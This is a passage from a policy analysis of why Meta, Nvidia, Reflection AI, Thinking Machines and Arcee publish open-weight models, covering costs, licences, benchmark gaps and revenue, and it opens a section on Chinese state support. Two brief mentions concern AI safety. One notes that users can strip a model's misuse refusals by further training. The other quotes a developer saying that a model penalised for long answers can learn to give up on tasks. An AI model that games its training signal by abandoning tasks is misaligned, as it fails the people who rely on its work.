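- American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and the government should reduce them.
- The law should protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".
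- The government should avoid any policy that delays American releases, even by a month.
- Export controls on chips have slowed foreign labs and should continue.

He also proposed that companies give the government early access to their strongest models, so that its engineers could find and fix security flaws without delaying a release.

His opposition to restricting foreign models is to his credit, since a ban would remove the main competitors to Glimmer and Spark. His position on distillation suits Meta better. Meta didn't need anyone's permission to train Glimmer on its own model's output, so new rules would affect it mainly if it wanted to train on the output of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Freedom to distill helps companies behind the frontier at the leaders' expense. Meta has also changed its view, as the early Llama licences banned using Llama's output to improve other language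 models.

The complaint about training data is harder to judge. American companies face copyright lawsuits over the books and articles they use for training, and publishing the weights may add to the legal risk because outsiders can search a downloaded model for copied text as long as they like. But most of the risk comes from training on the material, which closed labs also do.

### Muse Spark Open

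Meta kept its promise nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published the weights of Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open after additional safety training. The model has 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It works with images, sound and text, and Meta built it mainly for coding and long tasks.

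The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Meta describes it as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others cannot. Meta has given its small model away almost unconditionally but kept some control over who profits from the large one, as it did with Llama's limit for very large companies.

Other businesses also gain from the release. Seven hosts and marketplaces, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, offered the model on the first day, and customers can get the weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The release also gives people a reason to buy Apple's expensive computers. Two Mac Studios together have a terabyte of memory, enough to hold Spark Open at one byte per parameter. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two take turns, reading the 42 GB of active weights for each token limits them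 to about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, but a company with thousands of customers would still need a host or its own data centre.

Meta called Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, but it held that position for less than seven weeks. In early December, Raschka's comparison ranked Amazon's Ergo first among American open models, at a level closed models had reached around 9 June. If Spark Open scored no higher than Ergo, it was at least 128 days behind the closed frontier when Meta released it, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1. Meta has therefore resumed publishing large models, but not as close to the frontier as in 2024.

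Spark Open was no longer Meta's newest work, either. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, mentions a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, that shares the same base model. Meta released Llama 3.1's weights at launch but offered Spark 1.2 only as a closed model for about the first two months. A delay like this lets a company charge the customers who most want the newest model. Because of the shared base, people who download Spark Open still get much of what went into 1.3, which makes the release more valuable than one from an abandoned line.

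Meta reported that Spark Open met the thresholds in its framework for the most severe risks. But users can train away the model's extra resistance to misuse, and Meta supplied tools for further training on the day it released the model. It published detailed test results with the model and said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. That order would matter little for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but outside experts who found a serious problem in Spark Open's full report could no longer stop the release.

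A change announced in August gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether models meet them. This power limits Zuckerberg if the directors use it, but it gives outsiders little assurance until the board has refused or delayed a model that management wanted to publish.

### What changed between April and August

Part of the answer is that less changed than the headlines suggested. Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models on the day he launched the closed one, and Axios had reported in April that Meta planned to resume open releases. In August he said Meta could resume them because Superintelligence Labs was now up and running. Meta may always have intended the closed Spark as a pause while the new team proved itself.

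Meta also had stronger commercial reasons to publish. Competition from Kimi K3 probably limited what Meta could charge for access to Spark, so M was smaller than Meta might have hoped in 2025. Businesses were worried about their AI bills, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown a need for strong models that people can run themselves. An American company could win customers who wanted such a model but not a Chinese one. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the return as one more attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy, and Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors.

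Washington's influence is harder to identify. Officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models in July, and Meta signed the open letter that followed. In early August the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. This came at most ten days before Glimmer's release, too late to have caused Meta to train it. The exemption could have made the decision on Spark 1.2 slightly easier, but it matters little because the tests are voluntary.

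None of the reporting on the August announcement mentions a grant, a government contract or legal protection in return for the weights. Zuckerberg also promised to publish Spark 1.2 without waiting for an answer to the requests he made the same day. Nolan thinks the strategy gives Meta a political argument for support, and Zuckerberg may have hoped that a strong American open model would make politicians more sympathetic, but that is different from responding to a policy that rewards publication.

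Meta's return therefore shows that a company with large revenue from elsewhere will sometimes publish a strong model without a subsidy. It gives much less reason to expect the same from Anthropic, which has no advertising business. Granting Zuckerberg's requests for looser rules on training data and distillation would also do little to keep Meta's next flagship open, because those rules would improve Muse Spark whether or not Meta published its weights.

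## Nvidia's Nemotron: open models from a seller of chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes its own open-weight language models, called Nemotron. Meta could afford to give models away because it made its money from advertising. Nvidia has a more direct reason, because anyone who runs a free model needs chips.

### How a free model sells chips

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. After production costs, it kept 74.8% of its revenue as gross profit. In the formula for when publishing pays, C is Nvidia's profit on the extra chips it sells, and M is close to zero because it earns little from selling access to models. Anthropic is in the opposite position. Fortune (2026) also noted that open-weight models could spread the use of AI around the world and so raise chip sales.

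Nvidia would also benefit from having more buyers. It reported that three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026. Some direct customers assemble servers for other companies, so these three may not be the final users. The biggest users of AI chips can afford to design their own. Google trained the largest Gemma 4 on its own chips, and OpenAI has developed one for inference. A hospital or a carmaker can't do that, so Nvidia is in a stronger position if thousands of such customers run their own models than if a few closed labs serve them all.

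Nvidia's sales figures don't yet show whether open models are having this effect. In the October quarter, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products. All other customers bought $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share of sales was 44%, up from about 31% a year earlier but down from 50% in April. These customers also include specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rent chips to the closed labs.

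Open models help Nvidia only if people run them on its chips. The company warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deployed it on competitors' platforms. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, so Chinese developers have a strong reason to make their models run well on Chinese chips. This gives Nvidia a reason to want strong open models from outside China.

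### The reported $26 billion

The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open models. It cited a financial filing and said that executives had confirmed the plan to WIRED. The filing was probably Nvidia's report for the quarter ending 26 October 2025, but the $26 billion in that report is what Nvidia had committed to pay cloud companies for computing.

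| Nvidia's fiscal year (ends in January) | Payments due |
|---|---|
| 2026, last quarter only | $1 billion |
| 2027 | $6 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion |
| 2029 | $5 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion |
| 2031 and later | $4 billion |

The period therefore runs a little over five years from late October 2025. Nvidia expected to use the computing for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its cloud service. It did not mention open models, and its research also covers robots, self-driving cars and chips. If the executives did confirm the figure, they may have meant that open models would get much of this computing, but the filing does not set aside $26 billion for them.

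Nvidia could also spend more on open models than these contracts suggest, because the $26 billion leaves out salaries and computing in Nvidia's own data centres. By July 2026 the cloud commitments had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. In April, Nvidia also expected to start leases worth another $32.4 billion, mainly for research data centres, with terms of 3 to 20 years. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this spending goes to Nemotron.

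Even the full amount would be easy for Nvidia to afford. The largest annual payment, $6 billion, is about one week of its operating profit at the October rate. To earn that back at a 74.8% gross margin, it would need extra chip sales of

$6 billion / 0.748 ≈ $8 billion a year,

or about 1.7% of its revenue. The sales have to be ones that Nvidia would not otherwise have made, though. A customer who would have run Qwen on the same chips adds nothing. And when chips are scarce, extra demand may lengthen the queue or raise prices before it increases the number sold.

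### The models

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | over 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | second half of 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion |

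Nvidia built the Nemotron 3 models for agents, which work through long tasks and produce a great deal of text. Ultra has a mixture-of-experts design and combines attention layers with Mamba layers. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work and memory needed per token grow with the length of the text. Mamba layers carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. This is faster for long texts but can lose details, so a hybrid model keeps some attention layers to look them up.

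Nvidia (2026) released Ultra on 4 June under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that covers a model's data and code as well as its weights. Lightning and Bolt have the same licence. Nvidia also publishes large collections of training data, along with software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The family's white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), promised to release the recipes and all the data that Nvidia has the right to redistribute. The models therefore fall somewhat short of being fully open, but Nvidia publishes much more than OpenAI, Google, Meta or Amazon does with its open-weight models.

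Other developers can use Nvidia's data and tools even if they don't want Nemotron itself. The technical report for another company's model, *Motif 3* (2026), cites Nvidia's training datasets and two of its training tools. The Nemotron models had about 45 million downloads by March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, far fewer than Gemma or Qwen.

Nvidia sometimes builds on another company's model. In October it released a small model for voice assistants, game characters and robots, made by further training Google's Gemma 4 (Nvidia, 2026). The model needs only about 4 GB of memory and is meant for Nvidia's graphics cards and small computers. It can help sell those devices whether Google or Nvidia paid for the original training.

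### How good the largest one is

Ultra's score of 48 on Artificial Analysis's index comes from version 4.0, according to labindex, a site that tracks model releases. Ultra was about six points behind China's Kimi K2.6 in mid-2026, and nine behind where the best closed models had been in April, probably on the same version. *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B*, a page from Doubleword, which sells access to the model, put it close to GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and ahead of DeepSeek's V4-Flash and a large Qwen3.5 model.

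Meta and Amazon have since overtaken Ultra, and Nvidia has not yet replaced it, because all its later Nemotron releases are smaller.

Speed is Ultra's main advantage. In Nvidia's tests, the base version, before its final training, produced up to five times as many tokens per second as GLM-4.5 and about twice as many as Kimi K2. It was faster despite using 55 billion active parameters, compared with 32 and 33 billion for the two Chinese models. But Nvidia ran the test on its own GB200 system, and both rivals were almost a year old when Ultra came out.

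A model that needs fewer chips could reduce Nvidia's sales. If Ultra produces five times as much text per chip as the model it replaces, a customer's use has to grow more than fivefold before that customer needs more chips. Nvidia is betting that cheaper tokens will lead people to use far more of them. It can also gain chip sales if Ultra's speed persuades a customer to choose Nvidia over a competitor.

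### The Nemotron Coalition

On 16 March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that would share expertise, data and computing to develop open models. Its eight founding members have different things to offer:

- Mistral AI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab train general-purpose models.
- Black Forest Labs makes image models.
- Sarvam makes models for Indian languages.
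- Cursor knows what programmers ask of a coding tool.
- LangChain makes software for building agents.
- Perplexity runs an AI search service.

The plan was to train a first model on DGX Cloud, publish it and use it as the basis for Nemotron 4. Members would get a strong base model without each paying for a full training run, and Nvidia would get data and advice from companies whose customers use agents every day. The members can also test whether a model is useful in real products, which a chip company would find harder to do alone.

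The coalition appears to have published no model yet. On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first, Nemotron 4 Super, would be released in early 2027. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026) reports that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow, and that the partners now include Databricks and the security companies CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode. Nvidia says Super will generate tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy", but outsiders can't check this until the model is released.

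### Is good enough enough?

To sell chips, Nvidia needs good open models to exist and run well on its hardware, but it doesn't need to publish the best one itself. It profits just as much when a customer runs Kimi or Qwen as when the customer runs Nemotron on the same number of Nvidia chips. So it has less reason than Moonshot or DeepSeek to pay for the last few points on a benchmark.

Its plans for Nemotron 4 are some evidence of greater ambition. The Information reported in August that the largest version would have at least a trillion parameters and that Nvidia wanted it to challenge the world's top open models. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) repeated the report and quoted Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, as saying that "every company and every country needs accessible frontier open models". Nvidia did not confirm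 the size. Employees had said the model could be ready by late autumn, but by December Nvidia had given a date only for Super.

Nvidia also has money at stake in the labs its models compete with. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. According to Jon Peddie Research, it agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years and which will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantee takes effect in stages, the first probably in fiscal 2029. If free models took so many of OpenAI's customers that it couldn't pay, Nvidia might have to cover part of the bill.

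Nvidia says the world needs both closed and open models, Axios reported, and this position is consistent with its interests. Customers who left OpenAI for an open model would still need chips, but some would choose a competitor's. Nvidia gains most when open models reach people who would never have paid frontier prices and the closed labs also keep growing. It has less reason to publish a model that would seriously damage OpenAI.

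The charge that Nvidia tunes its models to its own chips is partly true. The company distributes Ultra and Lightning in NVFP4, a number format that its recent chips process directly. The format uses a little over half a byte per parameter, so Ultra takes up about 300 GB. Other chips can run the models after conversion, but may run them more slowly. The licence allows anyone to convert the weights, and people have done so. For example, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* is a version of Bolt for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on many kinds of hardware, including Apple's computers.

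Nvidia's influence over open models will grow if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, which it agreed to buy in September 2026 for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and support competitors' chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computing. Nvidia could keep these promises and still make its own chips the easiest choice. But driving developers away would hurt Nvidia, because it benefits from the site having as many models as possible.

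Nvidia also has little commercial reason to worry about misuse, since it profits from selling more chips but would bear only a small part of the damage. In July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open models for cyber defence, and said that the risk of misuse was not unique to open systems. Its new Model Risk Bench helps businesses test models for security problems before using them, but does not prevent deliberate misuse. Ultra probably added little to the danger because stronger Chinese models were already available. If Nemotron 4 were the strongest open model, Nvidia would need a better argument that releasing it was safe.

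### Could Nvidia's money replace public money?

Nvidia shows that an American company will publish large models, with much of their data, without a subsidy, so a government that paid it to release Nemotron would mostly be buying what it already gets for free. Its models can also support national projects. In August, Nvidia said that Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialised models on Nemotron, and announced a partnership with Japan's government on national AI infrastructure. This suits Nvidia, which can supply both the models and the chips.

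Public money could pay for work that helps Nvidia less. Scientists need models with complete training data, and the public would benefit from open models that run equally well on competitors' chips. Public money could also pay for independent safety tests, especially ones that might delay a release. Nvidia pays for some work of this kind, including part of a grant to Ai2, but it can stop when the work no longer suits its business.

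Several changes could make Nvidia stop publishing open models. If most users of open models moved to Google's, Amazon's or Chinese chips, Nvidia would be paying to help its competitors. If Nvidia began to earn a lot from selling access to its own models, M would rise and Nvidia would have a reason to keep the best ones closed. A sharp fall in AI spending would make $6 billion a year harder to justify. And if other companies published good enough models, Nvidia could leave the expensive training to them and adapt their models to its hardware, as it did with Gemma 4.

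Nvidia has also lost Huang, the executive most closely associated with the policy, who helped write the July letter in favour of open weights and resigned in November. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals* reported that Wall Street analysts expected his departure to hurt the company. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running it for now. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super less than three weeks after he resigned, but most of that work must have begun under him. The next chief executive's decisions about the larger Nemotron 4 Ultra will better show whether the policy depended on Huang.

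## Reflection AI, Thinking Machines and Arcee: start-ups that publish their weights

Nvidia, Meta and Google pay for open models out of profits from other businesses. Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI are American start-ups that have no such profits and pay with investors' money. All three published large open-weight models in 2026, which shows that private investors will fund such models at least once. Investors are less likely to keep funding them if a start-up can't earn back the cost of a model that anyone can copy.

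### Reflection's two years without a model

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in early 2024 to found Reflection AI, which planned to build agents that write software. When the investment firm Lightspeed announced its backing in March 2025, it did not mention openness, according to Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter. By October 2025 the plan had changed, and Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* announced that the company had raised $2 billion to build open models at the frontier.

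Antonoglou told Turing Post that Reflection wanted to do large-scale reinforcement learning, which needs a strong base model. Llama 4 was too weak and no other Western company had published a good enough model, so Reflection decided to train its own, which made it a competitor to Meta.

| Announced or reported | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (two rounds) | $130 million | about $545 million |
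| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion, including the new money |
| Spring 2026 | about $2.5 billion | $25 billion, before the new money |

Reflection said in October 2025 that it had found a "scalable commercial model" but did not describe it. Laskin told TechCrunch that Reflection would make money from large companies building on its models and from governments that want AI under their own control. The company would publish weights but keep most of its data and training methods private.

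Reflection's first model was due in early 2026. From February, managers said only that it would come later in the year, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. In March, nobody could join the waiting list for Reflection's one product, Asimov, a tool that answers questions about a company's code. Investors still roughly tripled Reflection's valuation that spring. Reflection presented its model, Beam, on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

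### What Reflection spends

Reflection rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX for about $150 million a month, under a contract that started in July 2026 and is worth up to $6.3 billion by the end of 2029. It also agreed in July to buy more than $1 billion of computing from the cloud company Nebius. The $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would cover both contracts for about two years if it spent nothing on salaries or data.

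Either side can now end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, so Reflection is committed to about $450 million at any time, less than the contract's maximum value. Anthropic, by contrast, can't cancel most of its computing contracts. If SpaceX ended the contract, Reflection would lose the chips, but it would have time to finish a model of Beam's size first, because Beam's two main training runs took about 50 days in total.

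The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for an estimate of what those runs cost. Pretraining, in which the model learned from 23.8 trillion tokens of text, took 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning took about 10,500 chips for four weeks. That makes

6,144 × 21.9 × 24 + 10,500 × 28 × 24 ≈ 10.3 million chip-hours.

At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the two runs would have cost about $51 million, or a third of the monthly payment to SpaceX. Most of Reflection's money must go on other things, such as experiments, about 230 employees, practice tasks bought from outside suppliers, and the larger model it is already training. A competitor who knew exactly what to do could probably make a model like Beam for much less than Reflection has spent.

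Reinforcement learning included more than 100 million attempts at tasks and took more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end, and Reflection saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. If the gains would continue, spending more on reinforcement learning would produce a better model, though Chinese labs can do the same.

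### How far Beam trails

Beam has 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters. The table shows some of the scores that Reflection published, in percent.

| Model | Total / active parameters | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beam** | 501 / 23 billion | 43.3 | 80.1 | 36.0 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 / 41 billion | not given | 63.8 | 29.7 |
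| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 / 55 billion | not given | 56.4 | 26.7 |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | 744 / 40 billion | 44.0 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 2,800 / 104 billion | 68.0 | 88.3 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 748 / 16 billion | 74.2 | 90.6 | 39.1 |

Beam does about as well as GLM 5.2 on the two agentic tests, so by this measure it was about four months behind a Chinese open model. GLM 5.2 was more than three months behind OpenAI at its release, which puts Beam at least seven months behind the best closed models.

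Beam looks weaker on independent scores. Artificial Analysis gave it 30 on the day of its release, which placed it tenth among open models, according to FutureSearch. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists 45 for GLM 5.3, 44 for Kimi K3 and 39 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Meta had published its model one day before Beam came out, so Reflection's claim that Beam advanced the Western open frontier was already doubtful. Reflection's tables leave out Meta's model. On a later, harder version of the index, Beam scored 18 in late November, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed model had 65 by early December.

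Reflection promotes Beam mainly as cheap to run, saying it needs a third to a quarter of the computing that many models of its class use. During reinforcement learning, the company penalised long answers. Antonoglou told VentureBeat that a model trained this way can learn to give up, since failing takes fewer tokens than solving the task, and that making Beam both successful and brief took a great deal of training (Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

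That may be true of the models Reflection chose, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a harder comparison. It scores far higher than Beam on both agentic tests and uses only 16 billion active parameters when it writes. Beam therefore has to finish a task in less than

16 / 23.4 ≈ 68%

of DeepSeek's tokens before it saves any computing. Marshall noticed that DeepSeek was missing from the chart in which Reflection compared token use. Antonoglou says Beam compares well with it, and Artificial Analysis's early tests did suggest that Beam uses unusually few tokens for its level of ability. A customer would still have to decide whether a cheaper attempt is worth a much lower chance of success.

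Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Reflection defines that rating by comparison with similar open-weight models, so Beam could earn it easily with Kimi K3 already available. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but people who download the model can remove that protection.

### Inkling and Trinity

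Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in 2025. The company released Inkling, its first model, in July 2026. Inkling is almost twice the size of Beam and weaker at programming, but it scored slightly higher on a test of short factual questions, with 43.9% against Beam's 41.8%.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently but began its fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sequoia has invested in Reflection, a competitor, so its account is not neutral. If it is right, a company founded by a former OpenAI executive found it easier to learn from Moonshot's model than from OpenAI's, because Moonshot allows such use and OpenAI prohibits it. Using Kimi's synthetic data saves money, but it also makes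 an American open model partly dependent on Chinese companies continuing to publish.

Reflection took a more expensive approach for at least part of its training, using an earlier version of its own model to produce the worked examples for Beam's first round of agentic fine-tuning. But some earlier training data came from "a collection of different models", which Reflection does not name.

Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open models without managing the chips. Customers pay for the computing, so Thinking Machines earns money when they use Tinker to adapt Inkling, even though the model's weights are free. However, Tinker also offers models from other companies, so Thinking Machines could run this business without training a large model.

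Arcee shows how little a large model can cost. Its team of about 30 people trained Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee put the cost of its Trinity family at about $20 million, including salaries and data, which is what Reflection pays SpaceX in four days.

Arcee ended the last stage of training early because it had limited time on its chip cluster, The Decoder reported. In April 2026 it released a reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under Apache 2.0 and called it the strongest open model ever released outside China, according to Data Phoenix. In Arcee's tests, the model scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on two sets of customer-service tasks, a much narrower achievement than matching Opus in general. Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and Amazon all released large models later in the year.

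People did use Trinity. The preview version processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months and was one of the most-used American open models there. But Arcee offered the preview for free, and use of a free service is weak evidence that anyone would pay. Suppose Arcee had earned an invented margin of 50 cents per million tokens on all of that use. It would have made

3.37 million × $0.50 ≈ $1.7 million in two months,

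or about $10 million a year. It would take two years to earn back $20 million, and few open models stay popular for that long.

### Paying for a model that others can sell

Reflection gave up little revenue by releasing Beam's weights, because few customers would pay for a closed version when Kimi K3 is better and free to download. The release also brought it attention. These reasons explain why a start-up would publish a model it has already trained, but it still needs a way to pay for the next one.

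Once Reflection publishes Beam's weights, it has to compete with hosts that paid nothing to train the model. It also makes Beam cheaper for them to run. It published compressed versions that fit on four chips instead of eight with almost no loss of quality, and a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for Beam to check, which makes Beam two to three times as fast. These savings may attract users to Beam, but they are available to every host and to any company that runs Beam itself. Partners such as Baseten set their own prices, while Reflection's own service was free at first.

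At the same hypothetical margin of 50 cents per million tokens, Reflection would have to sell 3.6 quadrillion tokens a year to cover the $1.8 billion it pays SpaceX. That is about 180 times the rate at which people used Trinity's preview on OpenRouter. Reflection can't realistically support itself by selling access, so it needs customers who pay for something besides tokens.

### Support, customisation and private deployment

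Reflection hopes that banks, ministries and other large organisations will pay it to install and maintain models on their own machines. Selling support for free software can work very well. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which earned most of its money from subscriptions to free software such as Linux. But Red Hat paid for only part of the work on Linux, which thousands of people at many companies write, while Reflection pays for all of Beam's training. If each customer brought in $5 million a year after costs, a hypothetical figure, Reflection would need 360 customers just to cover its payments to SpaceX.

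Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reported that Reflection agreed in May to supply models to the Energy Department and the Pentagon. Reflection also has a sales arrangement with Dell and plans for a large data centre in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda without a price. One large contract could quickly bring in substantial revenue, but an agency can also sign a memorandum, test a model and buy nothing.

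Much of the money that governments spend on AI under national control may also go to companies other than these start-ups. Turing Post quotes an estimate by the research firm Gartner that spending on nationally controlled cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026. Most of that pays for chips, buildings and cloud services, and a government that has bought them can run a free model on them.

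Customisation has a similar weakness, because the customers with the most money can often do it themselves. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, made its Thomson models by further training two of Alibaba's Qwen models. It used no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 chips. This is strong evidence that customising open weights is useful, but not that the original developer gets paid. A smaller company might need to hire someone, but any consultancy can download Beam and offer the same service. Reflection's advantages are that it knows the model best and has unpublished training data and tools.

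### Restrictive licences, delays and closed products

A developer can use its licence to make large hosts share their income. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, as does Amazon's licence for Ergo. Reflection gave up this option by choosing Apache 2.0. It may have had little choice, because a host with many good free models can ignore one it would have to pay for. Such restrictions are worth more to a developer whose model is already in demand.

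Delaying the release of a model's weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, depends on demand in the same way. Reflection waited 11 days to release its weights. A start-up could charge for a longer period of early access only if its model were better than the models customers could download elsewhere, and Beam was not.

A start-up can also publish its general model and sell a specialised product built around it. In November Reflection gave approved commercial partners access to Laser, a tool that searches for security weaknesses by trying to break into a system. Restricting access makes sense for safety and also gives Reflection something to charge for. But if products like this bring in most of its revenue, the company will have a reason to put its best work into them and publish less.

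Sequoia proposes to lower the cost of open models instead. It wants closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic to sell American and allied companies the right to train on their models' answers, with a delay and with limits on dangerous subjects. This would give start-ups a legal American source of training data and make them less dependent on models such as Kimi. The obstacle is the price, because a closed lab would want to be paid for the customers it might lose to the resulting free model, and a start-up that can't earn much from free weights could hardly afford that.

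The best evidence that a company can earn money this way is the French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models. FutureSearch puts Mistral's annual revenue at roughly $312 million two and a half years into its business. That would cover the costs of a company like Arcee many times over, but it is about a sixth of what Reflection pays SpaceX. Mistral has also kept some of its models closed, so not all of this revenue comes from published weights. FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection will have revenue at a rate of $35 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. The range is so wide because Reflection has hardly any sales on which to base a forecast.

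### Why investors pay anyway

Investors do not need Reflection to make a profit soon. They may hope that it becomes the standard supplier for organisations that refuse to use Chinese models, or that a larger company buys it. Nvidia, which owns a stake of about $800 million, also gains whenever Reflection rents Nvidia chips or somebody runs Beam on them. It has brought Reflection and Thinking Machines into its Nemotron Coalition.

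The Financial Times reported on 10 October that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, wrote that Nvidia might also take on Reflection's staff and technology without buying the whole company, an "acqui-hire" that could avoid a long competition review. There was no news of a deal by 25 November. A sale could reward the investors even if Reflection never earned much from its models, but it would leave one fewer independent developer. Nvidia would probably continue to publish weights, but a buyer that sells access to models might not.

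The money raised so far also does not clearly show whether investors would put in as much without policy support. Reflection told investors that governments would be major customers, so they were partly betting on public spending. If that spending does not come, the company could cut its computing, look for a buyer or keep its next model closed. The Apache licence guarantees that Beam stays available but does not require Reflection to publish anything else.

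Arcee's budget suggests that private money can keep producing some American open models, because a $20 million model needs only modest sales to recover its cost. Catching up with Kimi K3.1 Pro is much more expensive. FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5% chance of having the top open model on Artificial Analysis's index at any time before 2028, even though Reflection has billions of dollars and is training a larger model.

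## Chinese developers: what state support did for open releases

The main evidence on whether government support leads companies to publish weights comes from China. The Chinese government has encouraged open-source technology for more than a decade, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have published many of the strongest open-weight models. But these companies also had commercial reasons to publish that Anthropic does not share. State support helped some of them grow, but there is much less evidence that it led them to publish their weights.

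### Encouragement came first, most of the money later

Chinese policy favoured openness before useful language models existed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces this policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, which encouraged open and collaborative innovation. The five-year plan that began in 2021 supported open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called specifically for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" in AI.

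By then the companies were already publishing model weights. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed in July. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts 32 Chinese open models up to 2022 and 337 up to 2025, using Epoch AI's data. Open models have outnumbered closed ones in China since 2023. The state therefore gave general encouragement before the releases, but introduced the policy aimed directly at open AI after many of them.

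General state encouragement can't explain much about open releases by itself. Jin and colleagues note that the United States also had policies favouring open-source AI before it tightened its controls on chip exports to China, and the leading American labs kept their best models closed anyway.

The Chinese government also put money into the companies, mostly at a late stage. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the shareholders of five leading start-ups to their ultimate owners. None of the five began as a state-owned company, and in the records WireScreen examined, state capital came later.

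| Company | Major open release | State money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | A national AI fund holds 0.28% after a funding round in June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | State funds and China Mobile had joined by May 2026; government bodies held 18.1% in August |
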